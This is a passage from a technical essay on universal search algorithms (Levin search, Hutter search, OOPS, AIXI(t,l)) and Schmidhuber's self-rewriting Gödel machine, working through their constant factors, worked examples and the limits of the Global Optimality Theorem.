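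The formulas do not support this. c_p is essentially the number of candidates, up to 2^1001 in the example, multiplied by the 10^6 steps needed to check each one. Faster checking reduces only the second factor. If each check took a single step, c_p would fall from about 10^309 to about 10^303. d_p would not change, because it comes from how process B divides its time among the time-bound programs. Redundancy also makes proofs longer, so a machine that enumerated holographic proofs directly would have even more candidates to check. Reducing c_p to anything like its logarithm would require a fast way to find proofs, and a method that found every l-bit proof in time polynomial in l would show that P = NP.

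Hutter's more modest suggestion, to replace brute-force enumeration with a better theorem prover, does reduce the number of candidates. If the prover reaches the right proof on its millionth attempt, a million replaces 2^1001 in the formula. The guarantee still holds if process A splits its time equally between the prover and the old enumeration. If the prover never found anything, c_p would only double.

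### What searches with large constants have solved

Levin search has a huge constant for the same reason, yet it has solved some problems that other methods failed to solve. In each case the programmer chose a language in which the solution was short.

Schmidhuber (1997), in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, searched for programs that write the weights of a neural network. One task was to learn to count the ones in a 100-bit string from only three training examples. The network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so every weight has to be 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, has trouble here because it adjusts only the weights whose inputs are 1 in some example.

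Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated the experiment with the same 13 instructions. After 17,384 steps, their search found the four-number program 1, 0, 2, 0. The first pair outputs the content of address 0, which is 1, and the second pair jumps back to the start. The program therefore writes 1 repeatedly until all 100 weights are set. The 1997 paper reports better generalisation than earlier neural network methods on such toy problems, but adds that large applications would require much more work.

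A harder test was a maze with 952 free fields, in which an agent could sense only whether the fields ahead, to its left and to its right were free. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, gave Levin search nine instructions, such as "go forward until the left field is free, then turn left" and a jump for making loops. After 97,395,311 steps it found a program that reached the goal by a shortest path of 127 steps. The program goes forward to the fifth opening on the left and turns left, and does this six times. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, did not solve the maze within a billion steps when its view was similarly limited. When it could see its exact position, it needed only about 695,000 steps on average.

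The same paper describes an adaptive version, which makes the instructions of each successful program more probable in later searches. In a second maze with seven goals, plain Levin search needed 27.8 million steps to find them all. The adaptive version needed 405,000, or 230,000 if it kept what it had learned from smaller sets of goals. Both adaptive results were obtained with a safeguard called the success-story algorithm, which undoes changes to the probabilities unless rewards come faster afterwards. On a set of five goals, however, the version that kept its earlier experience needed 345,000 steps, against 237,000 for the one that started afresh.

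Schaul and Schmidhuber describe the underlying trade-off in *Towards Practical Universal Search*. In a general-purpose language, the fastest program for a real problem may well need 50 bits or more, which means a slowdown of about 10^15. A specialised language reduces the slowdown but covers fewer problems. Their example has only two solvers for logical formulas. One is slow but handles every formula. The other is often fast, but it never halts on formulas with no solution, and its speed depends heavily on a random seed. Their search gives a third of its time to the slow solver, a third to the fast one with its first seed, and a third to the fast one with all other seeds. The search is never more than three times slower than the better of the two solvers, which is practical, but it can no longer discover a new algorithm.

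### OOPS and the Towers of Hanoi

A machine can also shorten new solutions by reusing old ones. Chedid credits this idea to Solomonoff, who proposed in 1985 that a program could consist of references to stored solutions. Suppose a new solution combines four 50-bit routines, for a total of 200 bits. If the machine has already stored them among about 1,000 routines, a 10-bit reference can identify each one. The solution then needs only 40 bits, and the constant shrinks by a factor of 2^160, or about 10^48.

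Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) applies this idea to a sequence of tasks. When a program solves a task, OOPS freezes it, so that later programs can call it or edit a copy but cannot overwrite it. On the next task, OOPS spends half its time on continuations of the latest successful program and half on fresh programs. If the aim is one program for the whole sequence, a fresh program must also solve all the earlier tasks. While OOPS is still writing a program, that program can redirect the search by changing the probabilities with which OOPS chooses the program's remaining instructions. OOPS is n-bias-optimal for a small n, such as 8.

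The main experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks. Searching through sequences of moves quickly becomes impractical as n grows, but a short recursive program can generate the solution. It moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others on top of it.

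At first, OOPS ran for a week on a personal computer without solving the Tower of Hanoi for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, writing k ones followed by k twos, for every k up to 30. It found a general program for this in about 0.3 days. Two to three days later it had a general program for Hanoi, which it used for every size up to 30 disks. The whole run took about four days and 679 billion steps, of which 33 billion carried out the 30-disk solution.

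The final program has ten instructions. The first three make the instructions of the earlier ones-and-twos program more probable, which raised the probability of the whole solution from 4.5 × 10^-14 to 9.3 × 10^-11. Schmidhuber estimates that this sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000, from years to days.

Schmidhuber gave OOPS a great deal of help. He chose the training tasks, provided the number of disks as an input, and supplied an instruction for moving a disk and two for exchanging the roles of the pegs. Most importantly, he wrote three instructions that put together the beginning, the recursive call and the end of a recursive procedure. Four of the ten instructions in the solution come from this set, so OOPS discovered only how to arrange the parts of a recursion. Schmidhuber calculates that with a language containing only the seven instructions used in the main part of the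 solution, OOPS could have solved the 10-disk puzzle in less than an hour without training. He adds that such a language would no longer be universal.

### Why a learned guide helps

All these searches follow the rule behind bias-optimality, which is that finding a solution with probability P takes about t/P steps if running and checking it takes t steps. For the maze, dividing 127 steps by the program's probability of 2.65 × 10^-7 gives 480 million steps. The actual search took 97 million, presumably because programs that hit a wall stopped before using up their time.

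| Search | Probability of the solution | Factor 1/P |
|---|---|---|
| OOPS on Hanoi, with seven instructions only | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 820,000 |
| Levin search in the maze | 2.65 × 10^-7 | 3.8 million |
| OOPS on Hanoi, after the easier tasks | 9.3 × 10^-11 | 11 billion |
| OOPS on Hanoi, without the easier tasks | 4.5 × 10^-14 | 22 trillion |
| Any 50-bit program, by length alone | 2^-50 | about 10^15 |
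| Any 1,000-bit proof, by length alone | 2^-1000 | about 10^301 |

Brute-force enumeration gives every string of length l the same probability, P = 2^(−l). A language model trained on proofs and programs can give a plausible candidate a much higher probability. Suppose it raises the probability of the 1,000-bit proof from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−20). Replacing 2^1001 with 2^21 in the formula lowers c_p from 10^309 to about 8 × 10^13 steps, which take less than a day at a billion steps per second. A large model needs far more computation than a simple enumerator to write each candidate. But even if each candidate took 10^13 operations instead of 10^6, the total would be about 10^21, or about 15 minutes on a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second.

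Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, use the ratio t/P to measure how long a language model needs to solve a problem whose answers a machine can check. They sketch a proof that Levin tree search, which always extends the branch with the lowest ratio of depth to probability, stays within t/P. Let c be the lowest ratio of any branch that reaches a solution. Until the search finds a solution, it extends only branches whose ratio is at most c, so the depth of each is at most c times its probability. The probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most c, and the search expands at most c states.

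The model alone does not give this guarantee. If it has any chance of starting a line of reasoning that never ends, the expected time to sample a complete answer is infinite. The search has to divide its time among several attempts, as Levin search does.

Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from training the guide equals the algorithmic mutual information between the training data and the solution, which is roughly the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's description. To raise a proof's probability from 2^-1000 to 2^-20, the training data must therefore contain 980 bits of information about the proof. This is plausible if the proof uses familiar techniques, but if it has nothing in common with earlier mathematics, the data contain almost no information about it and the full constant remains.

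Length is also an obstacle, because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. A model produces text one token, or short piece, at a time. If it writes the 1,000-bit proof as 40 tokens and gives the right token an average probability of 71%, the whole proof has a probability of about 2^-20. At the same average, a 4,000-token proof has a probability of about 2^-2000. The average would have to be 99.7% to keep the longer proof at 2^-20.

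### Measured savings

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) reports one direct comparison, in which two systems had to learn 250 algorithms from examples of inputs and outputs, as human participants had done. The earlier system searched up to 500,000 programs for each new example, in a programming language built for the task. The new model made only five proposals, yet its results fitted the human data far better. It used 100,000 times fewer candidates, which is equivalent to about 17 bits of program length. However, the comparison measures similarity to human learners, not success at the task. It also counts proposals instead of computing time, so the saving in total work may be smaller.

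Another system, in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), samples a fixed number of programs from a language model and keeps the one with the fewest errors on held-out examples. The model can be unreliable, because if each proposal has probability p of being good, about 3/p proposals give a 95% chance of at least one good program. For p = 2^-20, that is about 3 million proposals. With 200 examples the system reached 100% accuracy, while language models trained directly on the same kinds of task failed even with 100,000. This saves data, and the system uses held-out examples where Hutter search would require a proof.

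Other researchers try to reduce the computation that the guidance itself requires. *Narcissus* (2026) guides an enumerative search for programs with an approximation built from a language model's proposals, rather than with the model directly. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* limits the number of queries to the model. An older way to reduce this computation is to store what a search has learned in the programming language itself. Özkural (2017), in *Gigamachine*, updates the probabilities of a grammar after every solved problem, but argues that this can add only a limited amount of information. The system therefore also adds whole solutions to the language as new building blocks. Özkural tested it only on toy problems.

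These systems search for programs that pass tests, not for proofs of correctness and running time. For proofs, the best evidence is that AI systems already find some that enumeration could never reach in practice. The Lean proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 is far longer than 125 characters. So the exponential constant comes from enumerating strings blindly, and a good guide can avoid most of it on some problems. Theorem 1 does not identify those problems, and its guarantee still has the original constant where the guide fails. Hutter search also cannot improve its own guide, because process A follows the same procedure however much the machine has learned.

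## Schmidhuber's case: a machine that may rewrite its own proof searcher

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that may rewrite its own proof searcher, unlike Hutter search, whose process A is fixed. A Gödel machine starts with one program for its task and another that searches for proofs. It may replace either once it has proved that the replacement raises its utility.

### What Schmidhuber wanted to change

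Schmidhuber's main objection to Hutter search and AIXI(t,l) is that their proof searchers are hardwired, so their constants never change. He says these constants typically far exceed 10^1000. In Hutter's formula, c_p exceeds 10^1000 once the proof is longer than about 3,300 bits.

Hutter search also proves more than its user may need, because process A lists a program only if it gives the right answer on every input. Suppose someone wants to multiply just one pair of n × n matrices, and both are zero off the diagonal. Multiplying the matching diagonal entries gives the right product in n multiplications. Process A can never list a program that does only this, because the program fails on other matrices. It could list a longer program that tests for the special case and otherwise uses a general method, but only with a proof that covers all matrices. A machine that accepts either a general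 proof or a proof about one input has more proofs to choose from, though the proof about one input is not always shorter.

Schmidhuber also wanted a machine that acts in an environment and collects rewards over a lifetime, whereas Hutter search only computes functions. Such a machine cannot compare two long-term strategies by trying both, because fully testing one would take its whole life. The success-story algorithm relies on measuring whether rewards improve over time. The Gödel machine tries to replace slow tests with proofs of their outcomes, since checking a proof usually takes only a small part of a lifetime. AIXI(t,l) also uses proofs to choose actions, but Hutter designed it only for expected reward. A Gödel machine can use any utility function that its formal language can express, such as worst-case reward.

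### The machine and its goal

A Gödel machine has a single life, which consists of steps t = 1, 2, 3, ... up to T. It may or may not know T in advance. Its state s is a string of bits that contains everything in its storage, including its programs, and Env is the state of its environment. At each step the hardware applies a fixed rule F:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)).

If the hardware is a Turing machine, s records the tape contents, head positions and internal state, and F is the machine's table of instructions. In *Gödel Machine*, a Serious Science lecture for a general audience, Schmidhuber explains that any traditional computer becomes a Gödel machine when it loads the right software, but that it still cannot compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

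The variables time, x, y and p are parts of s. The hardware writes the current step number into time and incoming signals into x, and no program can overwrite either. The machine writes its outputs, such as control signals for a robot arm, into y, and p holds the software.

The usual goal is to maximise the expected reward in the rest of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + r(time + 1) + ... + r(T) | s, Env].

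Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E_μ is the expected value under the probability distribution μ, which describes how the environment reacts. The machine may have only the information that μ belongs to some set M of distributions. The sum starts at the present step, so it excludes past rewards. It takes into account the computing time spent searching for proofs, because the machine could have used that time to earn rewards.

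Ordinary computing problems also fit this form. In Schmidhuber's travelling salesman example, the only reward comes at the deadline, step T, and equals 1 divided by the length of the best route found so far. Another example is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine that produces and verifies a proof or disproof after t steps receives a reward of 1/t.

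The initial software, p(1), consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the computing time in a fixed ratio. The problem solver, e(1), reads inputs and produces outputs. The programmer can use any existing method for it, including Hutter search or AIXI(t,l). In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, calls the two parts Solver and Searcher. A third part, Scheduler, divides the time between them. Searcher can inspect the code of all three and modify it, but at first only if it has a proof that the modification is beneficial.

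### Axioms about the machine itself

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs a formal system, A, that describes its hardware, environment, goal and program. Schmidhuber divides the axioms of A into six kinds.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes s | Unless the program jumps, the instruction pointer in bits 1 to 64 goes up by one |
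| Reward | The value of inputs and the costs of actions and computing | Total reward rises by 3 whenever the environment sets bits 17 and 18 to 11 |
| Environment | What the programmer knows about how inputs arise | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty and string handling | Arithmetic, probability, statistics and operations on bit strings | The standard axioms of probability theory |
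| Initial state | The contents of storage at step 1 | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u |

The environment axioms can be weak, stating only that the inputs follow some computable probability distribution, or strong, giving complete rules for how the environment evolves. Stronger axioms let the machine prove more, but they also do more damage if the programmer has made a mistake.

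Formal proof is possible even in an uncertain environment, because the theorems can be about probabilities. Schmidhuber's example is a theorem that if certain bits of s and x have certain values now, a particular input will have a probability above 99.8% at some step within the next 15,597. Machine learning researchers routinely prove similar theorems about expected rewards. Because real hardware makes errors, Schmidhuber also suggests a version of the machine in which every theorem holds only with a stated probability.

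The initial-state axioms describe p(1), and p(1) contains the axioms. A text cannot contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else, because it would have to be longer than itself. Schmidhuber answers that a program can still print its own text. Such a program can store a description of its instructions and print it twice, once converted into instructions and once unchanged. Similarly, p(1) does not have to store every initial-state axiom. A short routine can reconstruct what any part of storage contained at step 1 and write the matching axiom when the proof searcher needs it.

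### Six instructions for writing proofs

The proof searcher does not go through strings of symbols as process A does. It runs programs called proof techniques, whose output is a proof. A proof technique can read every part of s and has a scratch area for temporary results. It also has six special instructions:

- get-axiom(n) adds the nth axiom to the proof.
- apply-rule(k, m, n) applies inference rule k, such as modus ponens, to theorems m and n and adds the result. If the rule does not apply, the searcher stops the proof technique.
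- delete-theorem(m) deletes theorem m to free storage. The rest of the proof can then no longer use that theorem.
- set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog, the program that would carry out the rewrite.
- state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of the current state and adds a theorem that records their contents.
- check() tests whether the latest theorem justifies running switchprog and, if it does, starts the switch.

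The shorter 2005 paper, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, lists only five of these. It leaves out delete-theorem, which saves storage but does not let the machine prove anything new.

A proof technique can extend a proof only through these instructions, so every proof it writes is valid, although most establish nothing useful. Process A, by contrast, has to discard almost every string it writes because the string is not a proof.

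With state2theorem, the machine can use observations in its proofs. In the diagonal matrix example, it could read the two matrices from x, record their entries as theorems, and then prove that multiplying the diagonals is enough for these inputs. It could also run a program and record the output, which is sometimes the fastest way to find out what the program does.

Each recorded theorem includes a time. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls state2theorem for bits 6 to 9 at step 7,770,000. The instruction takes 5,555 steps to check that the bits are readable and to read the clock, so the resulting theorem is that these bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555.

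The check is necessary because some parts of s change while the machine reads them. The instruction pointer, for example, moves with every instruction, including those that try to read it. If state2theorem finds that the requested bits might change, it adds nothing to the proof. The hardware could store a copy of such fast-changing values at regular intervals, and the machine can sometimes deduce a value it cannot observe directly.

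Steunebrink worked on this problem when he built Sleight, a programming system in which running programs can inspect and change themselves. According to MIRI's interview, Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and can interrupt a program between any two of them, which gives about 50 million opportunities per second on a desktop computer. Sleight normally pauses a program while inspecting it. Steunebrink points out that automated reasoning methods commonly assume that their data stay the same during reasoning, which is false when the data include the reasoner's own changing state.

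Observations can also contradict the axioms. If an environment axiom implies that an input will be 0 and state2theorem then records a 1, the system contains a contradiction and can prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber notes that a wrong prediction does not necessarily cause a contradiction if its probability was below 1. This is a reason to write environment axioms in terms of probabilities.

### The target theorem

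The proof searcher is looking for a target theorem, which has this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

Switchbit is a single bit that starts at 0. Setting it to 1 starts an uninterruptible transfer of control to switchprog. The expression s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) is the state at step t₁ with switchbit set to 1 and everything else unchanged. The left side is therefore the expected future reward if the machine runs switchprog, and the right side is the expected future reward if it keeps running its present software, including the search for other rewrites.

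The theorem refers to a future step t₁ because proving and switching take time. Suppose a proof technique produced a proof that switching at step 1,000 was better than continuing, but finished it only at step 5,000. The machine's state would have changed by then, so the proof would not apply to the new state. A proof technique therefore has to set t₁ late enough for the machine to finish the proof, check its last line and prepare the switch.

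The instruction check() first tests whether the last theorem has the required form, then whether enough time remains to set switchbit before t₁. If either test fails, it stops and nothing changes. Otherwise it sets switchbit to 1, reads the clock repeatedly until t₁ has passed, and starts switchprog. No other instruction can set switchbit or start switchprog. Once running, switchprog can overwrite everything in s except the parts reserved for the hardware, so it can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and check() itself.

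### The Global Optimality Theorem

The target theorem compares one proposed rewrite with leaving the software as it is. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to rule out a greedy choice, in which the machine takes the first improvement it finds and may miss a much better one. The theorem covers any utility function that the formal language can express, and it assumes that A is consistent. It states that whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, the utility of starting the current switchprog is higher than the utility of waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

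The proof is short. With switchbit at 0, the machine continues to search, and it will run any better switchprog for which it later proves a target theorem. The right side of the inequality therefore already includes the benefit of all these later rewrites. If waiting for one of them were at least as good as switching now, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not prove it. (Strictly, this last step requires A to be sound, since a consistent system can still prove something false.)

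Suppose a machine has a million steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. Rewrite R would double its reward to 2 units per step but delete the proof searcher. If the machine keeps searching instead, after 100,000 steps it will find another rewrite that raises its reward to 3 units per step.

| Choice | First 100,000 steps | Remaining 900,000 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run R, which deletes the searcher | 200,000 | 1,800,000 | 2,000,000 |
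| Keep searching | 100,000 | 2,700,000 | 2,800,000 |
| Run a version of R that keeps the searcher | 200,000 | 2,700,000 | 2,900,000 |

The target theorem is false for R, even though R doubles the machine's income. The theorem is true for the version that keeps the searcher, provided the searcher then finds the later rewrite just as quickly.

The same reasoning applies to the machine's ability to improve itself. A system that learns can have a second system that improves its learning method, a third that improves the second, and so on. Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine needs only one level, because each side of the inequality includes the effects of all later rewrites that would follow from the choice it represents. The machine evaluates a change to its proof searcher the same way it evaluates a change to how a robot walks.

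A rewrite might also replace the utility function with one that assigns enormous rewards to doing nothing. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, replies that the machine would first have to prove the replacement useful under its present utility function, which would not count those rewards.

Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. The Global Optimality Theorem still holds, but with the weaker conclusion that switching now is at least as good as waiting. The machine can now act when two choices are equally good, but it may also make rewrites that achieve nothing.

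### The initial proof searcher

The Global Optimality Theorem holds for any initial proof searcher, even a very slow one. For the initial searcher, Schmidhuber proposes Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), which applies Levin search to proof techniques. Each technique w has a probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions, P(w) can be K^(−l(w)), where l(w) is the number of instructions in w. In phase i, BIOPS takes each technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i), runs it for at most 2^i · P(w) steps, then undoes its changes to the scratch area. A proof technique can end the search only by calling check() after it has proved a target theorem.

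Searching for programs that write proofs can be far faster than searching for the proofs themselves, because a short program can write a long proof. Suppose a proof is a million bits long because it repeats the same argument for each of thousands of storage cells. A search through all strings would try about 2^1,000,000 candidates. A loop of ten instructions might write the same proof in 2^20 steps, or about a million. With K = 16, the loop's probability is 16^(−10) = 2^(−40). BIOPS runs the loop for long enough in phase 60, after spending at most 2^61 steps, or about 2.3 × 10^18, on running proof techniques. Undoing their effects might double this figure. A machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would need a few seconds.

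Schmidhuber's bound for BIOPS measures a proof's difficulty with an integer k. If some technique w needs at most f(k) steps to produce a proof of difficulty k, no matter when it starts, then BIOPS needs O(f(k)) steps, because it takes on the order of f(k)/P(w) steps and P(w) does not depend on k. The limit f(k) must hold for every starting time because a technique can read inputs and other parts of s that change, so it may write different proofs at different times.

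The O() in this bound hides the factor 1/P(w), which is about a trillion in the example, so the initial searcher has the same weakness that Schmidhuber criticises in Hutter search. But BIOPS is part of p(1), and the utility function counts every step it wastes, so replacing it with a faster searcher can raise utility. If BIOPS remains after the first rewrite, it can also use OOPS to build on proof techniques that have already succeeded. The machine must still find that first rewrite with the original searcher and its original constant factor. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems a programmer should add as axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch.

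### One rewrite from proposal to execution

Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Suppose this subroutine looks up earlier theorems, occupies bits 5,001 to 6,000 of s, and takes 40 steps each time it runs. A different version would take 20 steps. The machine has a lifetime of 10^12 steps, and at step 7,000,000 BIOPS starts running a proof technique w, which does the following:

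1. It writes a short program in the scratch area. The program copies the new subroutine over the old one, resets switchbit to 0 and returns control to p. The instruction set-switchprog then makes this program the current switchprog.
2. It calls get-axiom to obtain the initial contents of bits 5,001 to 6,000 and the hardware axioms for the instructions in both versions.
3. It uses apply-rule to prove that both versions always return the same result, that the new one saves 20 steps per call, and that nothing will overwrite these bits before step 9,000,000.
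4. It proves that copying takes 3,000 steps, which the machine recovers after 150 calls, and that the searcher will make far more calls than that.
5. It uses the reward and utility axioms to derive the target theorem with t₁ = 9,000,000.
6. It calls check() at step 8,400,000. There is enough time left, so check() sets switchbit to 1 and waits until step 9,000,000 has passed.

Now switchprog runs, copies the new subroutine into place and returns control to BIOPS, which continues its search. Waiting and copying have taken about 603,000 steps, less than a millionth of the machine's lifetime. If w had finished after step 9,000,000, check() would have done nothing. BIOPS would have run w again in the next phase, and w could have read the clock and set a later t₁.

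The proof only has to establish which side of the inequality is greater, without calculating the expected reward on either side. If the new searcher does everything the old one did, but sooner, the machine loses almost nothing by switching and can use each later improvement for longer. This argument requires faster searching to have some value. If there were no improvements left to find, the copying would waste a little time and the target theorem could be false.

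If the subroutine accounts for 30% of the searcher's running time, making it twice as fast makes the whole search about 18% faster. Order-of-growth notation would ignore this gain, but u includes it, and every later search benefits. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that the approach is nevertheless extremely difficult in practice because such proofs are hard to construct.

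Besides changing a subroutine, a rewrite can give the proof searcher a different share of the time, add proved theorems to the axioms to shorten later proofs, or make the problem solver run experiments to learn about its environment. Schmidhuber describes a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that proves it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

He expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. In one of his examples, which uses the relaxed target theorem, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that setting off now is better than going hungry. It can then rewrite its plan for the next half hour and leave everything else for later.

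### Leaving AIXI(t,l) for a lever

Schmidhuber also describes a case in which the machine abandons an asymptotically optimal problem solver. The programmer uses AIXI(t,l) as e(1), in an environment where the machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. Before its first action, AIXI(t,l) examines every possible proof up to some length l_P in a set-up phase. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) gives the set-up time as O(l_P² · 2^l_P). Schmidhuber's papers give O(l_P · 2^l_P), as does Hutter's earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

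Even if l_P is only 100 bits, Hutter's later formula gives about 10^34 steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second for 100 years completes about 3 × 10^18. If the machine ran AIXI(t,l), it would therefore spend its whole lifetime on the set-up phase and never press the lever.

Meanwhile, the proof searcher is running. Suppose each press of the lever takes one second and earns 1 unit of reward, and the axioms include this fact. The searcher can propose a switchprog that stops the set-up phase and starts pressing. If it finds the proof within a day, the machine can still earn about 3.15 billion units. The machine would lose 3,600 units for every hour it waited for a different rewrite, and no rewrite could do better than pressing the lever. The target theorem is therefore true, and its proof can be short. The new program can also delete the proof searcher, since there is nothing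 left to improve.

The set-up phase takes constant time, so it disappears from the asymptotic guarantee of AIXI(t,l), but it counts in full towards u. But the example depends heavily on the axiom about the lever, which AIXI(t,l) does not have. A programmer who knew the axiom could have written the lever-pressing program directly. The example shows that a Gödel machine can avoid a constant delay that its problem solver cannot. It is much weaker evidence that the machine would find improvements its programmer had missed.

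### The four methods compared

The guarantees for Levin search, Hutter search and AIXI(t,l) depend on a fixed procedure that divides computing time or selects programs. The Global Optimality Theorem does not depend on such a procedure. Its guarantee applies to each rewrite separately and is relative to what the machine would otherwise have done, so it gives no limit on the machine's total running time.

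| Method | Task | What is fixed | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | Search problems whose solutions are quick to check | The whole search procedure, including each program's share of the time | Running time within a constant factor of the fastest program, counting the time to check answers |
| Hutter search | Computing any well-defined function | The order of the proofs and the time shares of the three processes | At most 5 times the proved time bound of any provably correct program, plus terms with very large constants |
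| AIXI(t,l) | Earning reward in an unknown environment | The search through proofs, the limits on policies and the rule for choosing among them | In every round, an estimate of future reward at least as high as that of any policy within the limits whose estimates provably never exceed its expected reward |
| Gödel machine | Maximising any utility function that its formal language can express | Only the hardware, including the clock and the incoming signals | Each rewrite has higher utility than continuing to search, given the utility function and the axioms at that time |

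## What the global optimality theorem does and does not show

The Global Optimality Theorem compares running the current switchprog with letting the present proof searcher continue. It does not compare the new program with every program the machine could run. Schmidhuber states this limit, describing the chosen rewrite as best "relative to the given resource limitations and initial proof search strategy". A later overview, *2006* (2007), is less careful, describing each rewrite as "necessarily globally optimal" in the sense of the utility function, even one that destroys the proof searcher.

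The standard is easy to meet when the searcher is poor. Suppose some program would earn 100 units per step, but the present searcher could not find it within the machine's lifetime. A rewrite that raises the reward from 1 unit per step to 1.1 may then be better than waiting, and if so, it is globally optimal in the theorem's sense. The theorem covers only the rewrites a machine makes, so it also holds for a machine that never rewrites itself.

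### What waiting might bring

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit per step. It finds a rewrite that earns 2 units per step but deletes the searcher, for a total of 2,000. If it waits, it might find a rewrite at step 100 that earns 3 units per step. The total would be 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800, and the target theorem for the first rewrite would be false. If it found nothing better, the theorem would be true. The machine cannot prove the theorem without a limit on how much it would earn by waiting.

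The proof is easy if an axiom states that no program earns more than 2 units per step. A machine that waits earns 1 unit for at least one more step, so its total is at most 1 + 999 × 2 = 1,999. If the axioms allow higher rewards, the machine must also prove that the searcher will not find another rewrite too soon. If the search takes k steps and the highest possible reward is m units per step, waiting earns at most k + (1,000 − k) × m.

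| Highest possible reward per step | Steps the search must provably take | Most that waiting can then earn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,999 |
| 3 | 501 | 1,998 |
| 5 | 751 | 1,996 |
| 10 | 889 | 1,999 |
| 100 | 990 | 1,990 |

The machine could simulate its own searcher to find out what the next 501 steps will produce, but on the same hardware this would take at least 501 steps. It needs a shortcut, such as a proof that no proof technique can produce another target theorem within 501 steps.

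Probabilities can replace these strict limits, because utility is an expected value. If the 3-unit rewrite has a 30% chance of arriving at step 100, and the machine otherwise stays at 1 unit per step, waiting has an expected utility of 0.3 × 2,800 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 1,540. The machine should then take the 2-unit rewrite, even though this destroys a searcher that had a 30% chance of finding something better. It should also take the 2-unit rewrite if the 3-unit rewrite is certain to arrive, but only at step 600, because waiting would then yield 600 + 400 × 3 = 1,800.

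A greedy machine would only have to prove that a rewrite is better than its current code, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search for others. This requirement avoids greed but makes the proof harder, and the theorem does not help the machine find that proof.

### Whether the machine would make even one rewrite

A participant in an online forum asked whether a Gödel machine would ever rewrite itself. If the first rewrite has to be better than everything the searcher might find later, it will look like a jump straight to the best strategy. That is easy to justify if the best strategy is to press a lever. The participant saw no reason to expect the search to succeed if the best strategy is uncomputable, or if the axioms are too weak to prove it optimal.

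The worry is strongest for rewrites that delete the searcher. A rewrite that keeps it is easier to justify, because later improvements are still available. The machine then has to prove that the search will go at least as well after the switch as it would have without the switch, but it doesn't need an upper bound on what later search will bring.

Even that can be hard. Proof techniques can read the machine's state, which the rewrite has changed, so the same technique may now produce a different proof. The machine also has to assign a value to rewrites that it will accept later because of proofs it has not yet found, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

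Schmidhuber accepts that for some environments and utility functions, the machine never proves a target theorem. Other tasks have short, trivial proofs, and usually nobody knows in advance which kind a task is. The answer to the forum question therefore depends on the axioms and the task.

The same participant suggested a simpler design, in which a fixed program M looks for proofs that some program O′ has higher expected utility than the current program O. When M finds one, it replaces O with O′ and keeps searching. Since a replacement does not end the search, M never has to work out the value of waiting. M stays the same, but O′ could be a self-modifying program with a faster prover, so the participant expected the design to keep most of the speed-up. But the design loses the protection against greedy replacements. O′ might use up a resource that a later program would have used better, or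 damage the hardware that M runs on.

### Why consistency is not enough

The published proof assumes only that the formal system A is consistent, but its last step works only if every target theorem provable in A is true. Consistency ensures only that A does not also prove the theorem's negation.

Suppose an environment axiom states that pressing a certain lever earns 5 units per step, but the lever does nothing. The machine, which earns 1 unit per step, proves that it should press the lever for the rest of its life and delete its other software. It has never pressed the lever, so no observation contradicts the axiom. The axiom system A is consistent, but the target theorem is false, and the machine earns nothing from then on.

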